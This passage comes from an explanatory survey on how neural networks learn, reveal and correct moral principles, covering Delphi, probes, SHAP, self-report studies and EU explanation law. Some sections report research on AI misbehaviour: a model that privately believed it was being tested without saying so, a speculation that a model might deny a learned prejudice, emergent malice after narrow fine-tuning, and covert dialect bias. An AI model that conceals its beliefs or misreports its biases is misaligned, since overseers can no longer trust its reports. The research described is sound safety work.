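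It would explain why the raters did not catch the problem. A rater who sees only one of the two questions, whether about leaving the call or about staying, may find "no" sensible. The mistake becomes visible only when someone compares the two answers. Maier concludes that ratings of single replies are not enough to detect such biases, and recommends testing models systematically for inconsistent answers.

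Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could greatly affect models' responses, and they reject earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments on these grounds. In a second study, Cheung and colleagues partly addressed this worry by rewording their dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, and both biases remained. Newer models have since replaced the four they tested and may behave differently.

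### More consistent but no more accurate

Checking for inconsistency would miss an error that a model makes every time. Training can make a model more consistent while leaving its systematic errors in place, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* found with Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. The researchers used 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and assigned the model an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, for each attempt. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and then judged them itself, comparing every pair in both orders. Training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

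If the judge's preference changed when the two arguments switched order, the comparison counted as a tie. This prevents the order from affecting the reward, much as averaging removes random errors. But a preference that holds in both orders still affects the reward. The judge favoured words such as "must" and "should", and the model came to use them much more often.

The researchers then tested the model's moral judgments on other material:

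| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change when the options change places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting a questionable framing from the user | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Siding with the storyteller is a systematic error, because the verdict depends on which party to a quarrel describes it. Having the other party tell the story would expose this error, but reversing the order of the options would not. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, made the model even more consistent, with only 2.1% of its verdicts changing with the order of the options. But it accepted the user's framing 29.0% of the time.

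The training rewarded arguments rather than verdicts, so the study does not directly show what happens when a network learns from labelled cases. The researchers also trained only one size of model and ran each version once. Two variations on the method produced the same split between consistency and accuracy, which makes a fluke less likely.

### Model verdicts as new labels

In that experiment, the model's preferences shaped its own later training. Developers can pass on a mistaken moral verdict more directly if they use one model's verdicts as labels to train the next. An and Du, for example, used worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4 to train a smaller model in moral reasoning.

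Suppose developers use the prejudiced network to label a new set of 10,000 cases like the first. It labels all 2,000 cases about homeless customers "permissible". A second network trained on these labels makes the same mistake, but it agrees with 100% of held-out labels instead of 96%. A perfect judge would agree with 80% of the new labels, down from 84% of the original ones. The original labels included 400 correct verdicts about homeless customers, so a careful reader could have noticed that the annotators disagreed. The new labels contain no such disagreement. If the first network had instead chosen each label at random according to its probabilities, about 400 correct labels would have remained and the error would not have grown.

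An error can also return through human annotators if they see a model's verdict before giving their own. Let e be the share of cases that they would misjudge unaided, and d the share in which they simply accept what the model says. If the model is wrong about every case in the group, the share of wrong labels becomes

e′ = d + (1 − d)e

Suppose a new group of annotators is less prejudiced and would misjudge 40% of the cases about homeless customers. Training on their unaided labels would correct the network, because most of those labels are right. But if they accept the old network's verdict a quarter of the time, e′ is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. Most of the labels are then wrong, and the next network misjudges every case. When e is 40%, any acceptance rate above one in six has this effect.

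Jiang and colleagues labelled data in this way for Delphi+, an improved version of their system Delphi. They selected 78,131 questions that people had put to Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender and other aspects of identity. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong.

Delphi+ was less biased than Delphi. It disagreed with 0.68% of the statements about human rights, compared with 1.30% for Delphi, and its error rate for socioeconomic groups fell from 6.07% to 2.02%. The rate for religious groups rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, but that is probably only one or two more errors. So the annotators must have corrected many of Delphi's mistakes, whatever influence its answers had on them. To measure that influence, the researchers would have needed a second group of annotators to label the same questions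 without seeing Delphi's answers.

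## How a learned principle can be found and read

Jiang and colleagues found signs of prejudice in Delphi because they suspected it and wrote statements to test for it. Other methods depend less on guessing correctly what a network has learned. Some use only the network's answers, while others record its internal activity.

### Questionnaires and contrast cases

Psychologists use questionnaires to find out which moral principles people hold. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, adapted three of these questionnaires for Delphi. They could use the network only through a public website that labelled each statement good, bad or neutral, so they couldn't ask it to rate its agreement from 1 to 7, as a person would. For a principle such as "an action is right if it is socially accepted", they wrote ten differently worded statements, then gave one point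 for each answer that supported the principle and half a point for each neutral answer.

Delphi's answers put individual autonomy ahead of religion and community, and ranked care and fairness highest and loyalty lowest. They supported the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally, but never the idea that a greater good can justify harming someone. According to Fraser and colleagues, this resembles the outlook of young, liberal, well-educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of Delphi's labels.

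They then checked whether these principles predicted Delphi's verdicts on particular cases. In nine of ten dilemmas, Delphi condemned sacrificing one person to save others, as expected. The exception was the trolley problem, where Delphi answered "It's ok" to pulling a switch that diverts a runaway streetcar from five workers to one. The questionnaires were much worse at predicting Delphi's verdicts on acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. People who care mainly about autonomy seldom condemn such acts, but Delphi condemned all five that the researchers tried. It also labelled 11 of 16 breaches of convention "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

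One explanation is that a general principle was just another statement for Delphi to label. Nothing in its training required its answer about a principle to agree with its verdict on the dog.

Wording also affected the results. Delphi's answers rejected both the claim that an action that follows society's traditions "can never be wrong" and the claim that it "may be wrong", although one of these must be true. On another questionnaire, its answers agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so the researchers had to add milder statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", to find any differences. The ranking of care above loyalty may therefore partly reflect how Delphi handled the word "sometimes".

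Contrast cases test a model's verdicts directly instead of relying on abstract statements. In a variant of the trolley problem, the only way to stop the streetcar is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Delphi's verdict was "It's not ok". But this case differs from the original in several ways: it involves physical force, uses the man's body to stop the streetcar, and contains the violent word "push". A cleaner contrast would drop the man through a trapdoor opened by a switch. If the verdict were still "It's not ok", neither the force nor the word "push" would be needed to explain it.

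The cases must also be ones where rival principles disagree. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a utilitarian and a believer in strict moral duties would both accept that ranking, so it doesn't show which principle Delphi follows.

### SHAP and LIME

Contrast cases show what one chosen feature does, whereas feature-attribution tools score every feature of a case by how much it moved the network's output towards or away from a verdict. One tool, LIME, makes many altered versions of the case, records the network's output on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a reward among members of a team. It calculates how much the output changes as each feature becomes known, averaged over the orders in which the features could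 become known.

The distance condition in Bench-Capon's hospital benefit shows how SHAP works and how it can mislead. Suppose that half of all patients are in-patients, half of claimants live near the hospital, and every other condition is satisfied. A network that has learned the condition accepts a claimant who lives near the hospital when the patient is an in-patient. Before SHAP considers either fact, the average output is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 when SHAP adds the fact that the patient is an in-patient, then rises to 1 when SHAP adds the fact that the claimant lives nearby. SHAP credits the whole increase of 0.5 to distance in that order and to patient type in the opposite order. It then averages the two orders, giving each fact 0.25.

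Suppose another network has learned the condition backwards and accepts people who live far from an in-patient or near an out-patient. The same arithmetic gives both facts a score of 0.25 whenever this network accepts a claim and −0.25 whenever it rejects one. A chart of the average size of each score would be identical for the two networks, even though they make opposite decisions about every claimant.

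Steging, Renooij and Verheij, who had repeated Bench-Capon's experiment, also tried both tools on the trained networks. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, they averaged SHAP scores over 500 ordinary cases and checked them against 120 LIME explanations, which did not contradict them. For networks with one hidden layer, the table compares the SHAP scores for patient type and distance with accuracy on the dedicated test set for that condition.

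| Training cases | SHAP scores for patient type and distance | Accuracy on the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | Patient type not in the top 20, distance similar to noise | 50% |
| 2,400 single-failure | High | 86% |
| 50,000 ordinary | High | 64% |
| 50,000 single-failure | High | 97% |

SHAP exposed the fault in the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. It also picked out most of the 12 relevant facts among 52 irrelevant ones, which is useful when nobody knows the rule. But the chart for the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases looked sound. Every relevant fact except the claimant's sex had a high score, and sex should have a low one because it affects the verdict only for people in their early sixties. Only the dedicated test revealed that these networks were using distance wrongly. Steging and colleagues conclude that neither high accuracy nor a sensible-looking explanation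 guarantees that a network has learned the right rule.

A high score for "deception" in a moral network would likewise not show whether the network followed "lies told in the course of one's job are wrong" or a better principle. Cases written in prose add another difficulty because their features are usually words. A prejudice against homeless people might therefore appear as several small scores for "rough sleeper", "dirty coat" and "no fixed address".

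### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. It learns from the activity produced by many labeled texts, and finds a direction in that activity that separates one label from the other. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, with one probe for each category in moral foundations theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences about its category, paired with neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

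The probes were almost always right on new sentences, though the test sets were tiny. Even a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The more interesting result concerns how the six directions relate to one another. For two directions a and b, the usual measure is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average for the moral directions was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. For six other probes, which detected things like verb tense and topic, it was 0.013, or about 89 degrees. So the moral directions overlap without merging into a single "this is about morality" signal.

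That overlap depends on the choice of neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the non-moral categories with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, the average similarity between their directions rose to 0.53, twice that of the moral directions. The moral overlap might also come from emotion, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more emotional than neutral ones. The experiments did not control for this.

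Moral foundations theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. The directions did not show this grouping. However, six categories can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance 10% of the time.

Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas in which two categories conflict. In one, a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. If the model represented this dilemma simply as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction d would lie in the plane containing the other two. The share of it that does is

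S = (d · e₁)² + (d · e₂)²

where d has length 1, and e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in that plane. S averaged 0.118 at the layer where it was highest for each dilemma, compared with 0.044 for planes made from two unrelated categories. The dilemmas therefore share something with their parts, but about 88% of each direction lies elsewhere. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral conflict itself.

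This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. The dilemmas were short narratives while the single-category sentences were plain statements, and a further analysis in the same work suggests that this difference in style explains why the two sets of directions differ. The directions are also noisy. A dilemma's direction counted as stable if retraining the probe on resampled examples gave directions with an average similarity above 0.7. A direction that barely passed would share only about half of itself (0.7² = 0.49) with a retrained copy, which makes the 12% figure less striking than it would be if retrained copies matched exactly.

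Probes also find concepts more readily than principles. A probe for loyalty can detect that a sentence concerns loyalty, but not whether the model counts loyalty as a reason for covering up a friend's crime. Nor can it show that the model uses the information, a problem that also affected the moral score in the Moral Machine network. To find the principle, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the loyalty direction while the model judged cases and see which verdicts changed.

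### What fine-tuning changed

If someone has fine-tuned a model on moral verdicts, researchers can compare its internal activity before and after. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and computed

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h is the activity at the model's middle layer. They did this separately for each of the first few tokens (words or parts of words). The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the differences to average out.

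The researchers used a tool to convert δ into related words. They also added a magnified δ to the model's activity while it wrote. When they did this with a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

To test how informative the results were, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. It could also ask the original and fine-tuned models five questions. GPT-5 identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the models. With 50 questions but no information about internal activity, it did so for 39%. With the activity differences, it got the details largely right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

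The researchers warn that these models were artificially easy to read. Every training example in a set shared a theme, so a model could lower its loss by always leaning towards that theme. When they mixed one part of ordinary text into ten parts of fine-tuning data, the traces became much weaker. With equal parts, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the broad subject. Mixing in other text also made some models learn less from the fine-tuning data. Broad training of the kind that produces a chatbot left few or no traces.

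Verdicts about lies in hospitals share a theme, so training on them would probably leave a trace in the network. But the trace might consist only of words such as "hospital" and "lie", and it could be the same if every label were reversed. The prejudiced annotators' cases would be even harder, because only a fifth of them involved a homeless customer.

Researchers can make a similar comparison with single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also report that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions. This fits the suggestion that a few hundred examples can select a principle the model has already learned from text.

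### Asking the model

A much simpler method is to ask a language model what principle it follows. The GPT-4o experiment on attribute weights tested how well this works. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two models on choices by 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between apartments that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and Macbeth chose the option with the larger total

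Σᵢ ωᵢ oᵢ

where oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing his preferences.

The better of the two correlations between described and actual weights was 0.54, which means the descriptions accounted for about 29% of the variation. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct descriptions for half of the characters and asked about the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlation for preferences that the fine-tuning had not supplied, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

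Other experiments support the same conclusion. Plunkett and colleagues recount that Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to take or avoid risks, using only examples of choices, and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. But a model might do this by working out its answer internally and then describing it, which would reveal little about the reasons for the answer.

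None of this establishes that models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may simply have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences as well as act on them. If the description is accurate, how the model learned to give it matters little to someone who wants to know the principle. It matters more when nobody can check the description, because if accuracy is a side effect of one kind of training, it may not occur with another.

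Moral principles may also be harder for a model to report than preferences about apartments, because developers train chatbots to avoid expressing prejudice. A model that had learned to excuse cafés for turning away homeless customers might therefore deny it. The denial could be sincere, in the sense that training had never connected the model's verdicts with that description of them. Repeating the experiment with moral weights, including some that most people would find shameful, would show how much this affects the accuracy of the model's reports.

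### Translating activity into text

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to turn a model's internal activity into text without asking the model to describe itself (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a pattern of activity and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the original activity.

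This process does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could develop a code in which a sentence about the weather stood for a pattern unrelated to weather. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. They supported these findings with other methods.

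Descriptions of a model's activity could be a good source of hypotheses about its moral verdicts. Suppose that a model excuses the café owner, and the description of its activity mentions "customers who lower the tone of the place". Researchers could then write pairs of cases that differ only in how respectable the customer looks. If the verdicts changed, they would have found an unsuspected principle. Otherwise, the description might be wrong, or the model might represent the idea without using it.

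In his *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. His team once aimed mainly for a complete account of how a network works, but over the past year it has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from complete explanations a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

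### Whether implicit principles are harder to inspect

A written principle, such as "A business may turn away homeless customers", can be read without a probe, and in that sense it is far easier to inspect than anything a network has learned. But the principle people state may not be the one that guides their decisions. Toulmin's commissioners agreed on their recommendations but gave different principles for them, so reading those principles would not have revealed how they reached agreement. Psychologists have also compared the weights people say they give to different considerations with the weights inferred from their choices. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found, and other studies have found people much less accurate.

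A human judge's unstated principles are also hard to test. The version of Dutch tort law that Steging and colleagues used involves ten yes-or-no facts, so 1,024 cases cover every possible contrast. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need eight and a half hours, and by the end she would be tired and remember her earlier answers. A network can judge all 1,024 in seconds, and researchers can give it two cases that differ in one fact without the first affecting its judgment of the second.

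This advantage shrinks when the cases are in ordinary prose. Thirty yes-or-no features already give more than a billion combinations, and a story about a lie has no fixed list of features. Producing verdicts takes the network little computation, but a person has to spend time checking whether each one is correct. If a network misjudges one case in 1,000, researchers need to check about 3,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

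Some contrasts need much less checking. If everyone agrees that it shouldn't matter whether a paying customer in a café is homeless, any pair of cases in which homelessness changes the verdict reveals an error, whichever verdict is right. Researchers could generate thousands of such pairs automatically and read only those in which the verdict changed. A network is therefore probably easier to inspect for a suspected prejudice than the people who labelled its training data. Unsuspected prejudices are harder to find, and activity differences or translated descriptions may help mainly by suggesting which pairs to write.

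When a computer applies the written principle, anyone can read the rule and be sure that it produces the verdicts. This is true of the explicit 22-weight model of Moral Machine decisions, which predicted people's choices only 1.2 percentage points less accurately than the neural network.

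## How a learned principle can be disputed and corrected

After a mistake is found in a network's verdicts, someone has to persuade the people in charge of the network that it is a mistake. Those people then have to correct it without making the network's other verdicts worse.

### What a person needs in order to object

Suppose a café turns away a homeless man who has the money to pay, and he wants to object. He needs to know why it refused him, or he can only guess what to argue against. He needs a standard that the café also accepts, such as a law or how it treats other customers. Somebody must also have a duty to answer him, or the café can ignore him.

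A customer turned away under a written rule, "We may turn away homeless customers", would know the reason at once. He could argue that the rule is unjust, or that it doesn't apply to him because he is staying with his sister. If the owner reasoned as a casuist does and said, "Last week we turned away a man who was shouting, and this is no different", the customer could reply even more easily that he hasn't been shouting, without having to propose a better principle.

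If the owner had typed a description of the situation into a network and got the answer "permissible", the customer would have had no reasoning to dispute. Domingos's formula suggests that a network could provide precedents by listing the training cases that contributed most to its output. But the network trained by the prejudiced annotators learned from 2,000 cases about homeless customers, so the customer would hardly weaken the verdict by showing that one of those cases differs from his own. A chatbot would offer reasons, but the experiment on attribute weights found that such explanations are only partly accurate.

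A bare verdict can also hide what kind of disagreement is involved. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that Delphi answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant. A person has to argue about a religious rule to dispute the first answer and about medical evidence to dispute the second.

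### The argument over Delphi

The coffee example is part of Talat and colleagues' broader argument against training networks to judge morality. They argue that a society's moral views change through debate, as they did over slavery and homosexuality. People can debate a norm only if they can see it and have the right to contest it, and they have neither that access nor that right when a network is trained on past verdicts. At best, the network's answers match a poll of the people who labelled its data, taken when they labelled it. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", since the majority's opinion prevails but nobody can take part in the decision.

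Talat and colleagues also argue that nobody is accountable for the verdicts. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a label she gave, but she has no control over what the network later outputs about other cases and may never hear of it. These objections would stand even if Delphi always agreed with its annotators, which is why they consider such systems unsafe at any accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues replied to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique. They say Delphi describes what people believe and does not tell anyone how to act. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They also say Delphi should not serve as a moral authority.

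The comparison would be more convincing if Delphi's answers looked like survey results. A survey might report that 80% of respondents would let the café turn the man away. Delphi's answer would be something like "It's okay", which doesn't show how many people disagree. Its developers could add an estimate of how many annotators would agree, which anyone could check by asking some of them.

The two sides also disagree about conflicting labels. Talat and colleagues say that varied opinions are useful for describing a population, but that a single moral standard built from them would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start from inconsistent judgments and work towards consistent principles. Philosophers do work this way, but a philosopher who discards a judgment gives a reason that others can challenge, whereas training favours whichever answer lowers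 the loss, usually the majority's. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies as these philosophical theories require.

Fraser and colleagues recount that users began posting examples of Delphi's flawed answers almost as soon as its website opened in October 2021. Delphi's researchers then made the site's purpose clearer and updated the software to stop it from giving racist and sexist verdicts. So outsiders can contest a network's verdicts and bring about changes, but here they depended on the researchers' goodwill. If a network refused someone a loan or a benefit, that person would need a right to an answer.

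### The right to an explanation in European law

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit insufficient. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling in case C-203/22. Under EU data protection law, the company responsible for the assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. The Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer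 may see.

Interpreted strictly, "principles actually applied" requires something like reading (c), an account of the rule that produced the decision, not just a rule that fits it. Few users of neural networks could supply that. But to follow the Court's suggestion about different data, they would need only contrast cases, which a network can produce in seconds.

Contrast cases can be accurate but omit an important factor. Suppose a company refuses a contract to anyone its network scores below 0, and an applicant scores −0.3. An extra €300 a month in income would add 0.4, and a different postcode would add 0.5. The company could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the contract, without mentioning the postcode. If most people in her district belong to one ethnic minority, she would probably want to dispute the use of her postcode.

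A person disputing a decision also needs a standard to compare the explanation with. If an office that ran Bench-Capon's hospital benefit told an in-patient's wife that living five miles nearer would have changed its decision, she could check this against the 50-mile limit in the rules, but most moral verdicts have no written rule to check.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, someone affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk areas include employment, education and access to essential services. The article would probably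 cover the Social Security office in Toulmin's story if the office were in Europe and used a network to decide claims, but it would not cover a café owner who consulted a chatbot.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's effective date, but an amendment came into force a few days earlier. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on the high-risk systems concerned. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes made by the amendment, none of them to Article 86, so the right seems to have formally existed since August 2026. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their area of use, and Article 86 applies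 to systems of that kind. A company could argue that it owes no explanation until the classification takes effect.

Both laws require someone to answer the person affected. Under Article 86, this is the organisation that uses the system, which may know no more about what the network has learned than the person complaining does. The organisation could also describe the "main elements" of a decision without stating the principle behind it.

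Implicit principles are therefore harder to dispute than written ones, mainly because no one has stated the ground for the decision. Whether there is an agreed standard and someone obliged to answer depends more on laws and institutions than on whether the principle is written. The Social Security office had a written rule, but that did not help the woman whose benefits the office cut. Where the law provides for appeals, a person can overturn a network's refusal without knowing the principle behind it, but the network will refuse the next applicant on the same ground. Someone has to state the principle before anyone can challenge it, and a single applicant has neither access to the network nor hundreds of other cases to compare.

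### Better cases as a remedy

Once people agree that a verdict is wrong, the most direct remedy is to train the network on better cases. Guarini (2006) considered using contrast cases to revise verdicts as well as test them. Suppose a woman believes that a café may turn away a homeless customer but not an otherwise identical customer who has a home. When she compares the two cases, she sees that homelessness makes the difference. If she decides that it shouldn't, she has to change one of her verdicts, but the cases do not determine which one. She could conclude that the café may turn away both customers.

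Guarini concluded that particularism may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of moral principle, and the example suggests why. The woman's claim that homelessness should not affect the verdict applies beyond the two cases, and without such a claim she would have no reason to revise anything.

The prejudiced annotators labelled 1,600 of their 2,000 cases about homeless customers "permissible" and 400 "wrong". If the network treats all of these cases alike, its developers would have to add more than 1,200 correctly labelled cases and retrain it to make "wrong" the more common label. If they corrected existing labels instead, 601 would be enough. Fine-tuning the network on new cases alone would probably take fewer, because the old labels would no longer contribute to the loss. But the 8,000 correct labels on other subjects would no longer contribute either, so the network's verdicts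 on those subjects could change too.

Delphi+ is a real example, produced by retraining Delphi on about 200,000 new pairs of questions and answers. Jiang and colleagues found that it was as accurate as Delphi on ordinary judgments. Among the statements about human rights, however, it improved mostly on those saying that people "have" a right, which Delphi may have interpreted as descriptions of the world. On those saying that people "should have" a right, the error rate fell only from 0.19% to 0.14%, or from about 15 statements to about 11. For socioeconomic groups, it fell from 1.21% to 1.01%, or from six errors to five. The new data may have changed how the network interpreted the sentences more than how it treated poor people.

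Retraining on single-failure cases had a clearer effect on the hospital-benefit networks, but Bench-Capon had written the rule and knew exactly which cases to add.

### Keeping a change within bounds

A correction is itself a narrow set of examples, so it can spread to subjects its designers did not intend. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways of limiting such effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. They wanted the model to learn the narrow task without becoming malicious in general, and tried these defences, among others:

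- **A KL penalty** on departures from the original model's answers to the training examples.
- **A persona vector**, the average difference between the model's internal activity when told to be evil and when told to be helpful. The researchers added it to the activity during training and removed it afterwards.
- **An evil instruction**, "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which the model received only during training.
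- **Interleaved data**, ordinary helpful examples amounting to 5% of the fine-tuning set.

Using a persona vector to push a model towards evil during training can help keep it good, because training changes weights in proportion to the gap between output and label. If a bad answer requires a score of 2 and the vector already supplies 1.5, the weights need to supply only 0.5, and only that 0.5 remains when the researchers remove the vector.

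The researchers chose interleaved examples either at random or by a score,

s = (L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε)

where L_orig is the original model's average loss on an example, L_mis is the average loss of several models that bad training data had already made malicious, and ε is a small number that stops examples with a tiny L_orig from dominating. If the losses are 0.5 and 1.5, the score is about 2. A high score marks an example that a malicious model would predict badly, so training on it works against becoming one. The researchers also removed refusals from this selection, because they made the model's answers less coherent.

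The first three columns below show the results of training on bad medical advice. The last column shows how well the model, under the same defence, learned a harmless algebra task in which signs such as + and × had swapped meanings.

| Defence | Malicious answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions | Score on altered algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
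| None | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.5% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 1.9% | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| Evil instruction | 9.8% | 4.8% | 52.5% | 34.6% |
| Random interleaved data | 4.4% | 13.3% | 52.0% | 28.5% |
| Selected interleaved data | 1.5% | 10.6% | 52.4% | 36.1% |

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected interleaved data work best overall. They chose the interleaved examples using only models trained on bad advice, yet the examples also reduced malicious answers from 4.0% to 0.3% when the model was trained on insecure code. The persona vector did well on insecure code too, but failed badly in a test with reinforcement learning. A smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training, but fell to 38% when the researchers added the vector at the same strength as before.

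The algebra scores may matter most to someone who wants to correct a moral principle. The KL penalty, which discourages departures from the original model's answers, prevented the model from learning that a familiar sign had a new meaning, and a moral correction often requires the same kind of change. If the original model excuses the café owner, applying the penalty to the training cases would help preserve that mistake. The penalty does not block all new learning, since the model learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better with it than without it. Applying it only to other subjects, as Soligo and colleagues did, should not impede the correction, but their models returned to the general solution when training continued without the penalty.

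The researchers tested for malicious answers with eight questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies. Regrading some of them with the larger GPT-4o gave the same ranking of defences. An answer counted as malicious only if it was also fairly coherent. A defence could therefore lower the score in the first column by making the model ramble, so the incoherence column is needed as a check. Most of the scores come from a single run. This kind of test can detect a model that has become malicious in general, but it would probably miss one that has only changed its verdict about one group of people.

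### Steering as a correction

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and alter a model's internal activity while it answers, which they call steering. Sauter and Schirmer, who had tested how added context affects models' moral choices, tried to control this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They recorded its activity on a dilemma with and without, for example, a vivid description of the victims' suffering, and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the description had made the model more likely to break a moral rule. If it raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the dilemma had a weight of 0.3, and if it lowered the probability, the weight was zero. Then they altered the activity h on new dilemmas by

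h′ = h + αs

where s is the average difference and α sets the strength and direction of the change. They finally rescaled h′ to the original length of h.

On 32 held-out dilemmas, positive values of α made the model more responsive to the added context and negative values made it less so. The same method worked for descriptions of benefits and for victims who were the model's own family. Instructing the model to ignore the context worked better than steering when the context described benefits, but not in the other cases. Steering lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and moral judgment by 1 to 3 percentage points.

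Steering is easy to undo, and its strength, α, can be set anywhere from none to full. Steering can also overshoot. At the strongest negative setting, the average effect of the context changed sign, so a fact that had counted in favour of breaking the rule now counted against it. Someone who wanted to remove the fact's effect would have to find the right α by testing.

A more serious problem is that a feature may be relevant in some cases and not in others. Homelessness should make no difference to whether a café serves a paying customer, but a hospital deciding whether to discharge a patient should consider that he has nowhere to recover. Steering a network to ignore homelessness everywhere would correct its verdict about the café but cause a new mistake about the hospital. Contrast cases can preserve that distinction if they include both kinds of case.

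### Prejudice that nobody mentions

A correction can also work on the cases developers test but leave the same prejudice in others. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared what language models said about Black people with how they judged writers of African American English when nobody mentioned race. Training on human feedback had made the models' statements about Black people more favourable, but the models still associated the dialect with negative traits. In hypothetical decisions, they gave its speakers less prestigious jobs and convicted them of crimes more often.

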